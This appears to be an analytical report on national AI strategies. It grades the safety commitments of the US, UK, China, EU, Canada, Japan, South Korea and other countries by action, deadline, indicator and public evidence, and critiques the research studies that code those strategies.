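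Ethical or responsible AI was a goal in 85 percent of the strategies, and economic competitiveness in 95 percent. But the strategies often discussed ethics in less depth, with less detail on implementation and resources. Azin and Zandhessami call ethical goals without matching instruments the most common misalignment in their sample, and in the abstract they describe the gap between ethics and regulation as a common vulnerability.

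The study's figures suggest a milder conclusion than its abstract does. The link between ethical goals and regulatory frameworks is among the four strongest in the study, present in 68 percent of strategies. The link between competitiveness and research funding is stronger, at 85 percent. Most strategies probably do connect ethics to regulation, but a substantial minority don't, and governments are more consistent about funding research.

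Even a score of 3 would not mean that a commitment can be evaluated. A strategy could earn full marks by explaining at length how a future law will protect people from biased algorithms, without giving a date for the law.

Bendob, writing for the Arab Monetary Fund, used software to analyse the AI or digital strategies of 11 Arab countries. The software scored each policy term higher the more often it appeared in one document, and lower the more other documents contained it. Bendob grouped the terms under the four headings of the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which rates countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. Terms about digital infrastructure dominated. "Guidelines", "privacy security" and "laws" scored moderately high.

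The study then compared each country's emphasis with its preparedness. For regulation and ethics, the correlation was -0.67, so countries with weaker rules tended to write more about rules. Bendob infers that ambition exceeds capacity and recommends turning intentions into programmes with deadlines, budgets and performance indicators. The recommendation is sensible, but the study did not check how many of the 11 strategies already include these.

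It could not have done so with this method. Bendob acknowledges that the analysis treats the prominence of a term as policy focus and does not evaluate its meaning or context. "We will pass laws on AI by 2027" and "AI needs no new laws" would both add to a country's score for "laws". The scoring also gives the least weight to words that every strategy uses, so ethics could score low because all 11 governments discuss it. The paper's reporting is also inconsistent. The abstract describes an "extensive incorporation of ethical concepts", while the results section finds regulation and ethics less prominent than infrastructure. The text calls regulation and ethics the region's lowest-scoring area of preparedness, at 0.115, but the table gives digital infrastructure a lower score of 0.111.

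### Coders disagree, and sometimes they are wrong

All of these studies depend on how someone interprets the text of each strategy. China's 2017 plan sets targets for the size of the country's core AI industry, including more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, but Pelissari and colleagues mistakenly write that the plan "does not mention any quantitative metrics or indicators". These targets are economic, so the researchers did not miss a safety indicator here, but China should not be in the group without any indicators. Researchers who missed some of the best-known numbers in any AI strategy could also have missed a safety target in a less familiar one.

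The same paper gives conflicting assessments of France. Citing an earlier review of European Union member states, it lists Finland, France and Hungary as the only ones with performance indicators for policy outcomes. Its own analysis finds that the French strategy has no indicators, and that Germany, which is missing from the earlier list, uses them systematically. The two assessments may rest on different documents or different definitions of an indicator.

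Judgements about ethics and risk vary at least as much. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, covers 34 strategies. Denford and colleagues recorded whether each strategy discussed a list of topics, then placed the country in a high, medium or low group on each of six aspects. China was low on "algorithmic management", with no credit for ethics, bias, transparency or trust, but high on "AI governance", which includes security, regulation, social inequality and risks. They also write that China devotes "very little energy to constraining possible negative outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with its top marks for risks and regulation. The analysis therefore offers support both for and against the claim that China's strategy neglected safety.

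In their results for North America, the United States was in the high group on all six aspects and Canada was in the low group on all six. Pelissari and colleagues put Canada among the five systematic users of indicators and the United States among the four countries that neither used nor planned them. Both findings can be right, because the number of topics a strategy covers is separate from whether it measures progress on them. A researcher who counts mentions of safety will therefore learn very little about whether anyone can check the promises.

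Researchers can reduce such errors by having two people code each text independently. Azin and Zandhessami did this and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their coders reached 0.78 when identifying goals and instruments and 0.72 on the harder task of scoring the links between them, both above the usual threshold of 0.7. Deciding whether a safety promise is "defined" would probably be harder still. Agreement between two coders who share a manual also does not guarantee consistency elsewhere in a study. For example, Azin and Zandhessami label Germany "risk-focused" in their list of countries and "rights-based" in their discussion.

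EUROSAI's audit contains similar slips. Its chart shows that 58 percent of the 12 countries, or seven, have a dedicated AI strategy. The text names only six with approved strategies, so the chart apparently includes Albania's draft. The audit also reports that 57 percent of eight respondents used certain ethical safeguards, which is impossible, though four out of seven would give that figure. With so few countries, one missing answer moves a percentage by several points, so country counts are safer to quote than percentages.

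### Old documents and missing regions

Many of the strategies in these samples are out of date. The strategies that Pelissari and colleagues date appeared between 2016 and 2021, and Canada and the United States have since published new ones. Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as "15-20" strategies from 2017 to 2025, but their table lists 20 countries and no document later than 2021. Their finding that recent strategies are more specific about implementation therefore does not cover the years after 2021, when governments began to set up AI safety institutes.

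The samples also leave out most of Africa. Pelissari and colleagues considered only one African country, South Africa, and had to drop it. Azin and Zandhessami meant their sample to cover Africa, among other regions, but their table has no African country. Neither does the list of 34 in Denford and colleagues. Bendob includes Algeria, Egypt and Morocco. For sub-Saharan countries, readers have to turn to separate surveys of African strategies.

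To count safety indicators properly, two coders would need to work independently from current documents and publish the passage behind each decision. Pelissari and colleagues partly did this by giving a page number for most of their matches, so readers can check them. But to find a target that a researcher overlooked, as happened with China's plan, someone has to read the strategy itself.

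## What have the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union promised?

These four governments employ some of the world's best-resourced AI officials, so a lack of expertise is a weak excuse for vague promises. Their safety commitments often name an action and a responsible body but less often give a date, and none of the ten graded below sets a measurable target for improving safety. China, the United Kingdom and the European Union make more exact promises about the economy than about safety, while the American plan is equally vague about both.

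### United States: agencies without dates

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists of short arguments followed by bulleted "recommended policy actions". The bullets are not numbered, and counts differ. Katten's *White House reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives "over 90" actions, while Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. Any figure for the share of the plan the government has carried out therefore depends on what counts as one action.

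Eight parts of the plan deal broadly with safety: the robustness of AI systems, evaluation, deepfakes, cybersecurity, secure design, incident response, national security risks and biosecurity. Together they contain 26 actions, one of which appears twice. The plan assigns all but four to at least one agency, which is an improvement on the terrorism strategies that GAO criticised. None of the 26 has a deadline. The only timing in Katten's summary is that the administration will act "in the coming weeks and months".

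The White House's central safety promise is to "evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks" together with the companies that develop them. The lead body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the nearest American equivalent of an AI safety institute. The risks include cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. The White House set no number of systems, no date and no duty to publish, so CAISI could keep the promise by evaluating a single model.

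The plan's only number on safety is that CAISI is to hold meetings "at least twice per year" for federal agencies and researchers to share what they have learned about building evaluations. This is one of the least important promises in the plan, but it is a delivery commitment, since outsiders attend the meetings and can count them.

The most demanding action concerns biosecurity. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle order the parts of a dangerous pathogen. The White House wants every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. It also wants enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". An evaluator could measure compliance with such a rule, for example by counting the funded institutions that follow it. But it is one of the four actions with no named agency, and it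 has no date.

Several other actions are worded so loosely that agencies could hardly fail to complete them. The standards agency NIST should "consider developing" its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline, and other agencies should "explore" using location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of certain countries. NIST would complete its action even if it considered the guideline briefly and rejected it.

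The plan is also uneven about publication. It calls for CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", its evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, but does not call for publishing the national security evaluations of American models. CAISI's practice so far fits this pattern. The three evaluations that the Wilson Center lists, one of them done jointly with the British institute, are all of Chinese models.

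The plan's economic actions are no more precise. It calls for stabilising the electricity grid "as much as possible". It proposes a research hub to study AI's effect on jobs but gives no opening date, and it sets no targets for data centres, retrained workers or business adoption. The White House gave agencies a list of tasks with no measures of progress, so the lack of precision is not specific to safety. At the end of August 2026, the Wilson Center could not verify progress on 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations from public sources.

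### A deadline, but no public evidence

The executive order of 2 June 2026, which binds federal agencies, is much more specific. It gives named officials 30 or 60 days for nearly every task (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

A deadline does not help much if the task is undefined. The Secretary of War had 30 days to "prioritize" the cyber defence of the department's systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". When the deadline arrived on 2 July, nobody outside the department could have established whether this had happened. Another 30-day task was to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. That is easier to check because a clearinghouse has members and a start date.

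The part on advanced models had a 60-day limit, which expired on 1 August 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency two main jobs:

- They had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
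- They had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The access period of "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a single day of access would be consistent with it. The period ends when the developer releases the model to selected partners, which may be well before the public can use it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, although the Action Plan also named biological and other weapons, so a model with strong biology skills but weak hacking skills could fall outside the arrangement.

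The order does not require any public reporting. The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the White House did not plan to release it. The administration was still refusing to share information about it in early November, according to The Information.

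The American government made a safety commitment with a defined product, named officials and an exact date, but outsiders still cannot establish whether it kept the commitment. "Early August" could mean the deadline day or several days later, though that hardly matters. It matters more that outsiders cannot compare the framework with the order, find out how many models the government has examined, or learn whether a developer ever changed a model as a result.

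Outsiders also cannot check whether participation is truly voluntary. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the Center for American Progress argues that developers now take part because they fear similar treatment. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, and its evidence on motives is circumstantial. The text of the framework and the number of companies that have declined to join would help settle the question, but both are secret.

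Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published hacking benchmark would help developers train their models for the test and might reveal to attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts this and proposes that officials keep the tests classified but publish a rough threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether their model is under review. Publishing an annual count of models examined, days of access and serious faults repaired would reveal equally little.

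Legislators with security clearance could check the rest. Tech Policy Press describes a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious AI incident. Even Congress seems poorly informed now, since several senators had to write to the administration to ask how the framework works.

### The Super Intelligence Force

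President Trump announced a task force on advanced AI on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Naming a leader gives parliamentarians and journalists a person to question, which many strategies do not. The task force will "reach out" to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This commitment has no defined end point, so one meeting with each group would satisfy it.

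The force's other task is to implement an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, but this wording commits nobody to doing so. If such a body is set up, the promises that matter will be the companies' own, and outsiders' ability to check them will depend on what the companies agree to publish.

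### United Kingdom: more money than measurement

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mainly a plan for growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the government as 50 recommendations, and ministers said they would take all of them forward. One is to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute a month later. That recommendation includes no figure for staff, money or models tested.

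The economic recommendations in the same document are far more exact. The government should increase the computing capacity it offers to researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. Each regulator should also publish an annual account of how it has enabled AI-driven innovation in its sector. Clifford could have asked regulators to publish the AI failures they had investigated too, at little extra cost, and the country would by now have the beginnings of a baseline.

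The Treasury announced money for safety later, on 24 October 2026, as part of a package of AI measures ahead of the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists three aims: spreading AI's opportunities to "every postcode", helping British AI firms to grow, and protecting the country from threats. Most of the itemised funding is for the third aim, with £415 million of £621 million allocated to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

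| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a new national laboratory | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Everything else in the itemised list | £206 million |

The biosecurity and institute figures come from *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026), which also reports another £60 million for the government's Sovereign AI Fund. On this evidence, Britain is putting about twice as much new money into security as into the other items combined, the opposite of what the Opportunities Action Plan would suggest.

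The two-thirds share for safety would be much lower under a different but equally reasonable classification. Only the institute's £120 million, about a fifth of the total, is for examining AI systems themselves. Most of the rest is for defending the country against people who might use AI to attack computers or make pathogens, and part of it is also industrial policy. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a minister's argument that Britain cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

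The institute tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, says it has "over a hundred" technical experts. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister also gave it a significant role in shaping international technical standards. An extra £120 million is a large sum for an organisation of that size. But funding is only an input, and the announcement that the government will "invest" the money does not commit the institute to a number of tests or reports.

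As reported, the £120 million also has no spending period, which was one of the faults in Canada's promise to its own institute. Budget documents usually divide spending by financial year. If the Treasury does that here, the promise will become a delivery commitment, but only to spend the money.

The biosecurity laboratory would be easy to check once it had an opening date, but its funding would be harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute "up to £200 million combined in resources", according to EconoTimes, alongside the government's £100 million. Like the American 30 days, the companies' figure is a maximum with no minimum. If the resources turn out to be computing time or access to models, their value will depend on prices that the two companies set.

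Ministers' statements in the same month were looser. The introduction to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promises that Britain "will be better protected" from AI's risks, but doesn't say how protection would be measured. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Because the government decides what is necessary, it could claim to have kept this promise whether or not it passed a law.

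Narayan's speech uses a historical comparison to support spending on the institute. Before 1833, Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them. The remedy was an inspectorate that began with four inspectors. The comparison is limited because factory inspectors had laws to enforce. A testing institute without enforcement powers can find a fault in a model but must rely on the developer to fix it.

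### China: dates for safety, numbers for industry

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017. The plan is in force until its final milestone in 2030 and, unusually, sets dates for safety goals as well as industrial ones.

| By | Core AI industry | Safety and governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
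| 2025 | More than 400 billion yuan | First system of laws, norms and policies, and a capability to assess and control AI safety |
| 2030 | More than 1 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws, norms and policies |

The industry and safety columns have the same deadlines, but only the industry column has quantities. Those figures are imperfect, since somebody has to decide which companies belong to the "core". The safety milestone is harder to measure because there is no test for when a capability to assess and control AI exists. *Anquan*, the Chinese word in that milestone, also means both "safety" and "security", so it is unclear which kind of capability the State Council meant.

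Whether China met the 2025 safety milestone is open to interpretation. By then the government had rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The generative AI rules require providers of public services that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. This could reasonably count as a first legal system and a working capability, though a critic could object that China still had no general AI law and that the assessments are partly about politics. A technical standard for the assessments lists content that violates "core socialist values" among the main risks.

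The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and publishes their names. The State Council could have used this count as an indicator so that outsiders could at least follow the work. A better indicator would have been the share of services that failed their first assessment, along with the reasons they failed.

The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, has the same imbalance. It aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main target is for the penetration rate of new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

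These targets would fail the test for an outcome commitment, despite looking exemplary, because the policy gives no baseline and doesn't define penetration. Seventy percent could refer to people, companies, or devices sold, and a phone with a built-in assistant might count toward all three. Canada's adoption target was also loosely worded, but it came with an official survey.

AI Plus promises to "establish and improve" systems for monitoring AI technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. It also mentions the dangers of opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates the whole policy, but AI Plus sets no date for the monitoring and emergency systems and makes no separate body responsible for them. "Establish and improve" is a standard phrase in Chinese policy documents,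 and officials can use it whether a system is missing or weak.

China's current five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted the recommendations that set its direction, calling for full implementation of AI Plus and stronger AI governance, with better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. Unlike most strategies, a five-year plan has an end date, so any promise in this one has an implied deadline of 2030. But a commitment to improve the law is again hard to measure, because a single amended regulation would count as an improvement.

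The planning agency went slightly further on 3 November 2026, saying that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* on the Chinese news site ifeng. Standards are promising for commitments because they are normally public documents with titles and dates. A list of the planned standards with a year for each would be enough for a delivery commitment. The promise to speed up legislation could be checked only against an earlier timetable for the law.

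### European Union: promises to propose

The European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI, first published in 2018 and revised in 2021, is a joint document of the European Commission and the member states. The Commission could commit itself to actions and dates, but for most national measures it could only encourage governments to act.

One of the revised plan's four aims is that AI should be "a force for good in society". That aim is only an aspiration, but under it are some of the firmest safety commitments in any of these documents. The Commission promised to propose a general law on AI in 2021 and new rules on liability for harm in 2022. It published the proposed AI law on the same day as the plan, so there was little risk of breaking that promise. It could more easily have broken the promise on liability, but kept it in September 2022 with two proposals.

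One of the Commission's two proposals, a revision of the rules on defective products, became law in 2024 and makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from faulty software. The Commission later withdrew the other, which dealt specifically with AI. The original commitment still counts as fully kept, because the Commission had promised only to put forward proposals. It could not have promised to enact them, since the European Parliament and the member states decide what becomes law.

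The Coordinated Plan gives figures for its economic goals. The Commission planned to invest 1 billion euros a year from two EU programmes, and to raise total public and private investment to 20 billion euros a year over the decade. The larger target is a weaker commitment because much of the money would come from private companies, which the Commission does not control.

The *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 gives still more weight to the economy. The Commission promised at least 13 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres open to researchers and companies, and up to five much larger "gigafactories". It wanted to mobilise 20 billion euros for the gigafactories and to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Although that deadline spans two years, anyone can check in 2032 whether the EU has met the capacity target.

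In the plan, safety mainly means compliance with the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The clearest new commitment was a service desk to answer companies' questions about the Act, planned for mid-2025. It opened that October, so an outsider can tell that the Commission kept its promise late. Most of the commitments in this section are harder to judge. It is debatable whether the desk is a safety measure, because it should help companies follow safety rules but the Commission presented it as a way to make the rules easier for business.

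The EU's main safety requirements are in the Act itself, so the action plan alone makes the EU appear to have promised less on safety than China.

### Ten commitments graded

The table applies the eight questions to two or three commitments from each government, as worded in the strategy or announcement. A dash means the question does not matter for a delivery commitment.

| Commitment | Action | Body | Deadline | Indicator | Baseline | Target | Public evidence | Money or staff | Grade |
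|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: evaluate frontier systems for security risks | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Aspiration |
| US: hold evaluation meetings twice a year | Yes | Yes | Yearly | – | – | – | Yes | No | Delivery |
| US: design a framework for pre-release access | Yes | Yes | 1 August 2026 | – | – | – | No | No | Aspiration |
| UK: invest £120 million more in the AI Security Institute | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Aspiration |
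| UK: legislate "wherever necessary" | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Aspiration |
| China: capability to assess and control AI safety | Partly | No | 2025 | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Aspiration |
| China: monitoring, warning and emergency systems | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Aspiration |
| China: safety standards for the whole life cycle | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Aspiration |
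| EU: propose liability rules | Yes | Yes | 2022 | – | – | – | Yes | No | Delivery |
| EU: open a service desk for the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Mid-2025 | – | – | – | Yes | Unclear | Delivery |

Ten chosen sentences cannot show what share of each government's promises outsiders can check, and the EU would look worse if its general aims were included. Some of the answers are also arguable. For example, a stricter reader might not count "twice per year" as a deadline, which would leave the United States with no delivery commitment.

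The grade of aspiration fits the American framework badly, since the framework is among the most precise commitments in the table and fails only because the evidence is secret. It would become a delivery commitment without rewording if the White House published it, if necessary with the sensitive parts removed. The other six aspirations need a better-defined action, and most also need a date.

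## What have other countries in the Americas, Asia, the Pacific and the Middle East promised?

South Korea's plan assigns its safety commitments to ministries and usually sets deadlines, which makes it the easiest to check of the eight examined here. Australia set an opening date for a safety institute. Canada and Japan promised to strengthen their existing institutes but gave no date. None of the commitments below is a full promise to measurably reduce harm from AI, although one sentence in the Canadian strategy comes close.

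### Canada's ten safety actions

Canada's strategy makes security and safety "paramount in AI development and use", according to *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026). The pillar on protecting Canadians contains ten "key actions". Four concern law and democracy:

- modernise consumer privacy legislation
- introduce online safety laws
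- protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference
- continue reviewing the law on the government's own use of personal data

The other six concern AI systems and their uses:

- invest 50 million dollars in the Canadian AI Safety Institute
- work on transparency, including watermarks for AI-generated content
- work with frontier AI companies against cyber and national security threats
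- create a certification programme for trustworthy AI products
- renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme
- speed up research on Canadian technology against fraud and cyberattacks

None of the ten has a deadline, and only the safety institute has a stated sum of money.

The economic promises are much firmer. The strategy lists 11 expected outcomes, and four have a target year. Three are for 2031: up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements, up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption, and a supercomputer. The fourth is the adoption target for 2034. The safety outcome, which is to protect Canadians, particularly children, against AI risks and online harms, has no number or year.

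The Canadian Press, in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), called the strategy "light on timelines and details". That is accurate for safety but a little harsh on the rest. In one case, the government named both a department and a deadline. The Department of Finance is to explore, by Budget 2026, ways to encourage people to reinvest gains from technology companies in AI startups. The action is weak, but parliament knows whom to ask about it and when.

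The strategy promises to "introduce" an online safety bill but gives no year. Ministers decide when to introduce a bill, although Parliament decides when it becomes law, so adding a year would make this a delivery commitment, like the European Commission's promise to propose liability rules. The promised certification programme would also become a delivery commitment if the strategy gave a year for it.

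The strategy describes monitoring and reporting AI incidents as a way to help people make informed choices, but none of its ten actions sets up a system for doing so. Without one, the government will have no baseline for any later promise to reduce harm.

The safety institute's funding is also unclear. An earlier briefing note for ministers, *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (Government of Canada), lists 50 million dollars over five years to create the institute. The 2026 strategy lists the same amount to "expand" it. The word "expand" suggests additional money, which would bring the total to 100 million, but the strategy does not mention the earlier sum. It also gives no spending period. Over five years, 50 million dollars is 10 million a year, but over two it is 25 million a year, enough for a much larger institute. The strategy could have included a period, as it does for its job-matching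 website, which gets 50 million dollars "over five years".

The closest thing to an outcome commitment on safety is the promise, in the chapter on culture, that AI systems inside the federal government "will perform equally well in both official languages". This matters for safety because a system that makes more mistakes in French could give French speakers wrong information about their benefits or taxes. An evaluator could test this by putting the same questions to a system in both languages and comparing the error rates, with a gap of zero as the target. The government would still have to choose the test, publish today's gap as the baseline, and set a date for closing it. Because a system could perform equally badly in both languages, a limit on errors in each would also be useful.

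### Opening a safety institute and expanding one

Australia's *National AI Plan* (2025) has one of the clearest delivery commitments in this group. The government set aside 29.9 million Australian dollars to establish an AI Safety Institute in early 2026. The institute is to "monitor, test and share information on emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms", according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan*.

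"Early 2026" is imprecise, but by the middle of the year anyone could check whether the institute existed. It did by June 2026, when the Government of Canada listed it as a partner with which Canada was sharing evaluation expertise.

Australia's commitment covers only the opening of the institute. The institute's remit includes no number of systems to test, no publication schedule and no deadline for passing warnings to regulators. A senator could confirm that the government opened the institute but would need other evidence to judge its work.

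Much of the protection described in Australia's plan was already in force when the government wrote it. *Keep Australians safe* (Australian Government), the plan's safety chapter, cites enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021 and criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes. These measures are stronger than a promise, but they are not new commitments. Further restrictions on "nudify" apps and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias are only under consideration, so the government could drop both without breaking a commitment.

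Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, the government promises to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute and expand its staff by recruiting technical specialists, but gives no number or date. The previous plan, which the Cabinet Office published in translation in January 2026, promised to double the staff "immediately".

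Headcount is a convenient indicator because the starting point is usually known. A slide from Japan's Cabinet Office puts the institute's staff at 31, so doubling would mean about 62. The slide gives the British institute, Japan's benchmark, about 200 people. The prime minister has talked of reaching a similar size, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. If the Japanese institute has 45 staff in 2027, the government will have kept its current promise to expand but missed its earlier promise to double, and will be far from the prime minister's ambition.

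Headcounts are also easy to inflate. The 31 include people who hold posts at other organisations. Adding another 31 people for one day a week each would double the institute's headcount but add only about six full-time equivalents. A better commitment would use full-time equivalents and list technical staff separately. The Japanese slide does list them separately for Britain, with 90 specialists among the 200.

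Budgets are also hard to compare. The slide lists 380 million yen for the Japanese institute, from a supplementary budget for fiscal year 2024, and an initial 100 million pounds, or about 20 billion yen, for the British one. The British sum is more than 50 times larger, but the two may not cover the same length of time. Governments also give these bodies different positions in the state, which Japan's AI Safety Institute says makes international coordination harder.

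More staff would not necessarily make systems safer because, according to JD Supra, the Japanese institute can neither fine a company nor approve a product. The second plan does include a promise to set up mechanisms that connect evaluation results to guidelines and ministries' work. If the institute published its recommendations and each ministry's response, the share of recommendations adopted would be a more useful indicator than the number of staff.

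### Japan's ministries without deadlines

Japan assigns responsibility much better than Canada does. Its plan lists the ministries for each action and, where several share the work, normally marks the one in charge. For example, one cybersecurity action involves 12 bodies, with the Cabinet Secretariat marked as the one in charge.

The governance section contains 17 numbered actions, none with a deadline. One is to write rules for government bodies that introduce AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks largely by themselves. The rules will be a public document, so adding a date would be enough to make this a delivery commitment. Another is to hold an international AI summit in Japan "at an early date".

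The government also promises to "set appropriate benchmarks and conduct monitoring" for the plan as a whole. The first plan, seven months earlier, contained the same sentence. Japanese officials have been quicker to set numerical targets for adoption. Digital Watch's *Japan plans large scale investment to boost AI capability* reports goals of raising the use of generative AI to 50 percent and later 80 percent, and a trillion-yen investment target.

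Japan's government intends to expand public advice services for people who suffer harm related to AI, and to help businesses set up their own complaints systems. If these services recorded complaints in a common format, Japan would have a rough count of harms by type, which could eventually supply the missing safety data. The count could rise even when harm is falling, because better advice services attract more complaints.

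### South Korea's quarterly deadlines

The *Korea AI Action Plan* (National AI Strategy Committee and Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) covers 2026 to 2028 and contains 99 tasks, which the committee broke down into 326 recommendations to ministries. By the committee's count, 81 were due by the end of March 2026, 185 later that year and 60 from 2027 onwards. A journalist could therefore start checking about four fifths of the recommendations in January 2027.

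Five of the recommendations on security show the range:

| Responsible body | Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and ICT | Set up a centre, led by the private sector, that shares and analyses information on AI security threats | End of 2026 |
| Ministry of Science and ICT | Build a system for continuous checks on the country's own AI models | End of 2026 |
| Ministry of Science and ICT, privacy regulator | Draw up measures against AI agents and robots that malfunction, misuse their permissions or leak personal data | End of 2026 |
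| National Intelligence Service | Build a red-teaming system and a permanent mock-hacking testbed for the public sector | June 2027 |
| Ministry of Science and ICT | Raise investment in new security technology to about 3 percent of the research budget | End of 2030 |

In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. The testbed is the commitment closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, because the recommendation explicitly covers the safety and privacy of AI as well as hacking. It doesn't specify how many systems testers will examine.

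Because the intelligence service has a leading role, outsiders may have difficulty finding out whether the testbed works, or even whether it has opened. The secret American framework for testing models before release has the same problem. There is more reason for optimism in the Korean case, because private security firms and independent hackers are to take part, so the testbed's existence should be hard to hide. The plan also requires the service to report its AI security activities and budget to the National Assembly under the usual legal procedures.

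The 3 percent promise has an indicator, a target and a date, but the recommendation does not give the current share. The target covers both AI and quantum technology, so spending on AI security could stay flat while the combined spending rose. The share could also rise because the overall research budget shrank. The figure should be easier to check than in most countries, because the committee counts the "integrated disclosure of government AI budgets" among its achievements, according to Digital Today.

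Many Korean deadlines are for producing documents. For example, the ministry and the privacy regulator can finish their measures on AI agents by December 2026 without making any agent safer. Finishing them is a reasonable first step, but the recommendation doesn't set the more important deadline, by which companies or public bodies must follow the measures. It also sets no deadline for addressing some of the gravest risks, AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which the intelligence service is to prepare for through research and international cooperation.

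The early deadlines also invite some scepticism. The committee finalised the plan in February 2026, as the Stimson Center notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, so ministries had only weeks to complete the 81 recommendations due by the end of March. Either much of the work was nearly done already or some of the dates were unrealistic. The results the committee later presented included about 300 subcommittee meetings and two plenary meetings. Koreans could judge progress far better from a public list showing which of the 81 recommendations had been completed.

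The plan sets a target of raising South Korea's share of the world market for system semiconductors from about 3 percent to at least 10 percent by 2030. This would be an outcome commitment if the plan named a source for the market data. The plan could have set safety targets in the same way, but none of its five security recommendations has both a baseline and a target.

### Brazil, India, Singapore and Israel

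Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 has a budget of about 23 billion reais, of which roughly 103 million, or less than 0.5 percent, is for supporting AI regulation and governance. India's national AI mission, approved in 2024, has a budget of 104 billion rupees over five years, of which about 205 million, or 0.2 percent, is for "safe and trusted AI".

These small shares are a poor measure of how seriously the governments take safety, because supercomputers and business subsidies cost far more than writing rules, and a regulator with good legal powers can achieve a lot on a small budget. The sums are useful mainly because both have a spending period, so anyone with access to the public accounts can check whether the money was spent.

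India published separate AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They include a national system for recording AI incidents, which Canada's list lacks. The action plan sorts its measures into short, medium and long term without giving years, and places the incident system in the medium term, so a ministry could describe almost any delay as consistent with the plan. If India added a launch date and a promise to publish annual totals, the system would be among the most valuable safety commitments in this group, because the totals could serve as a baseline.

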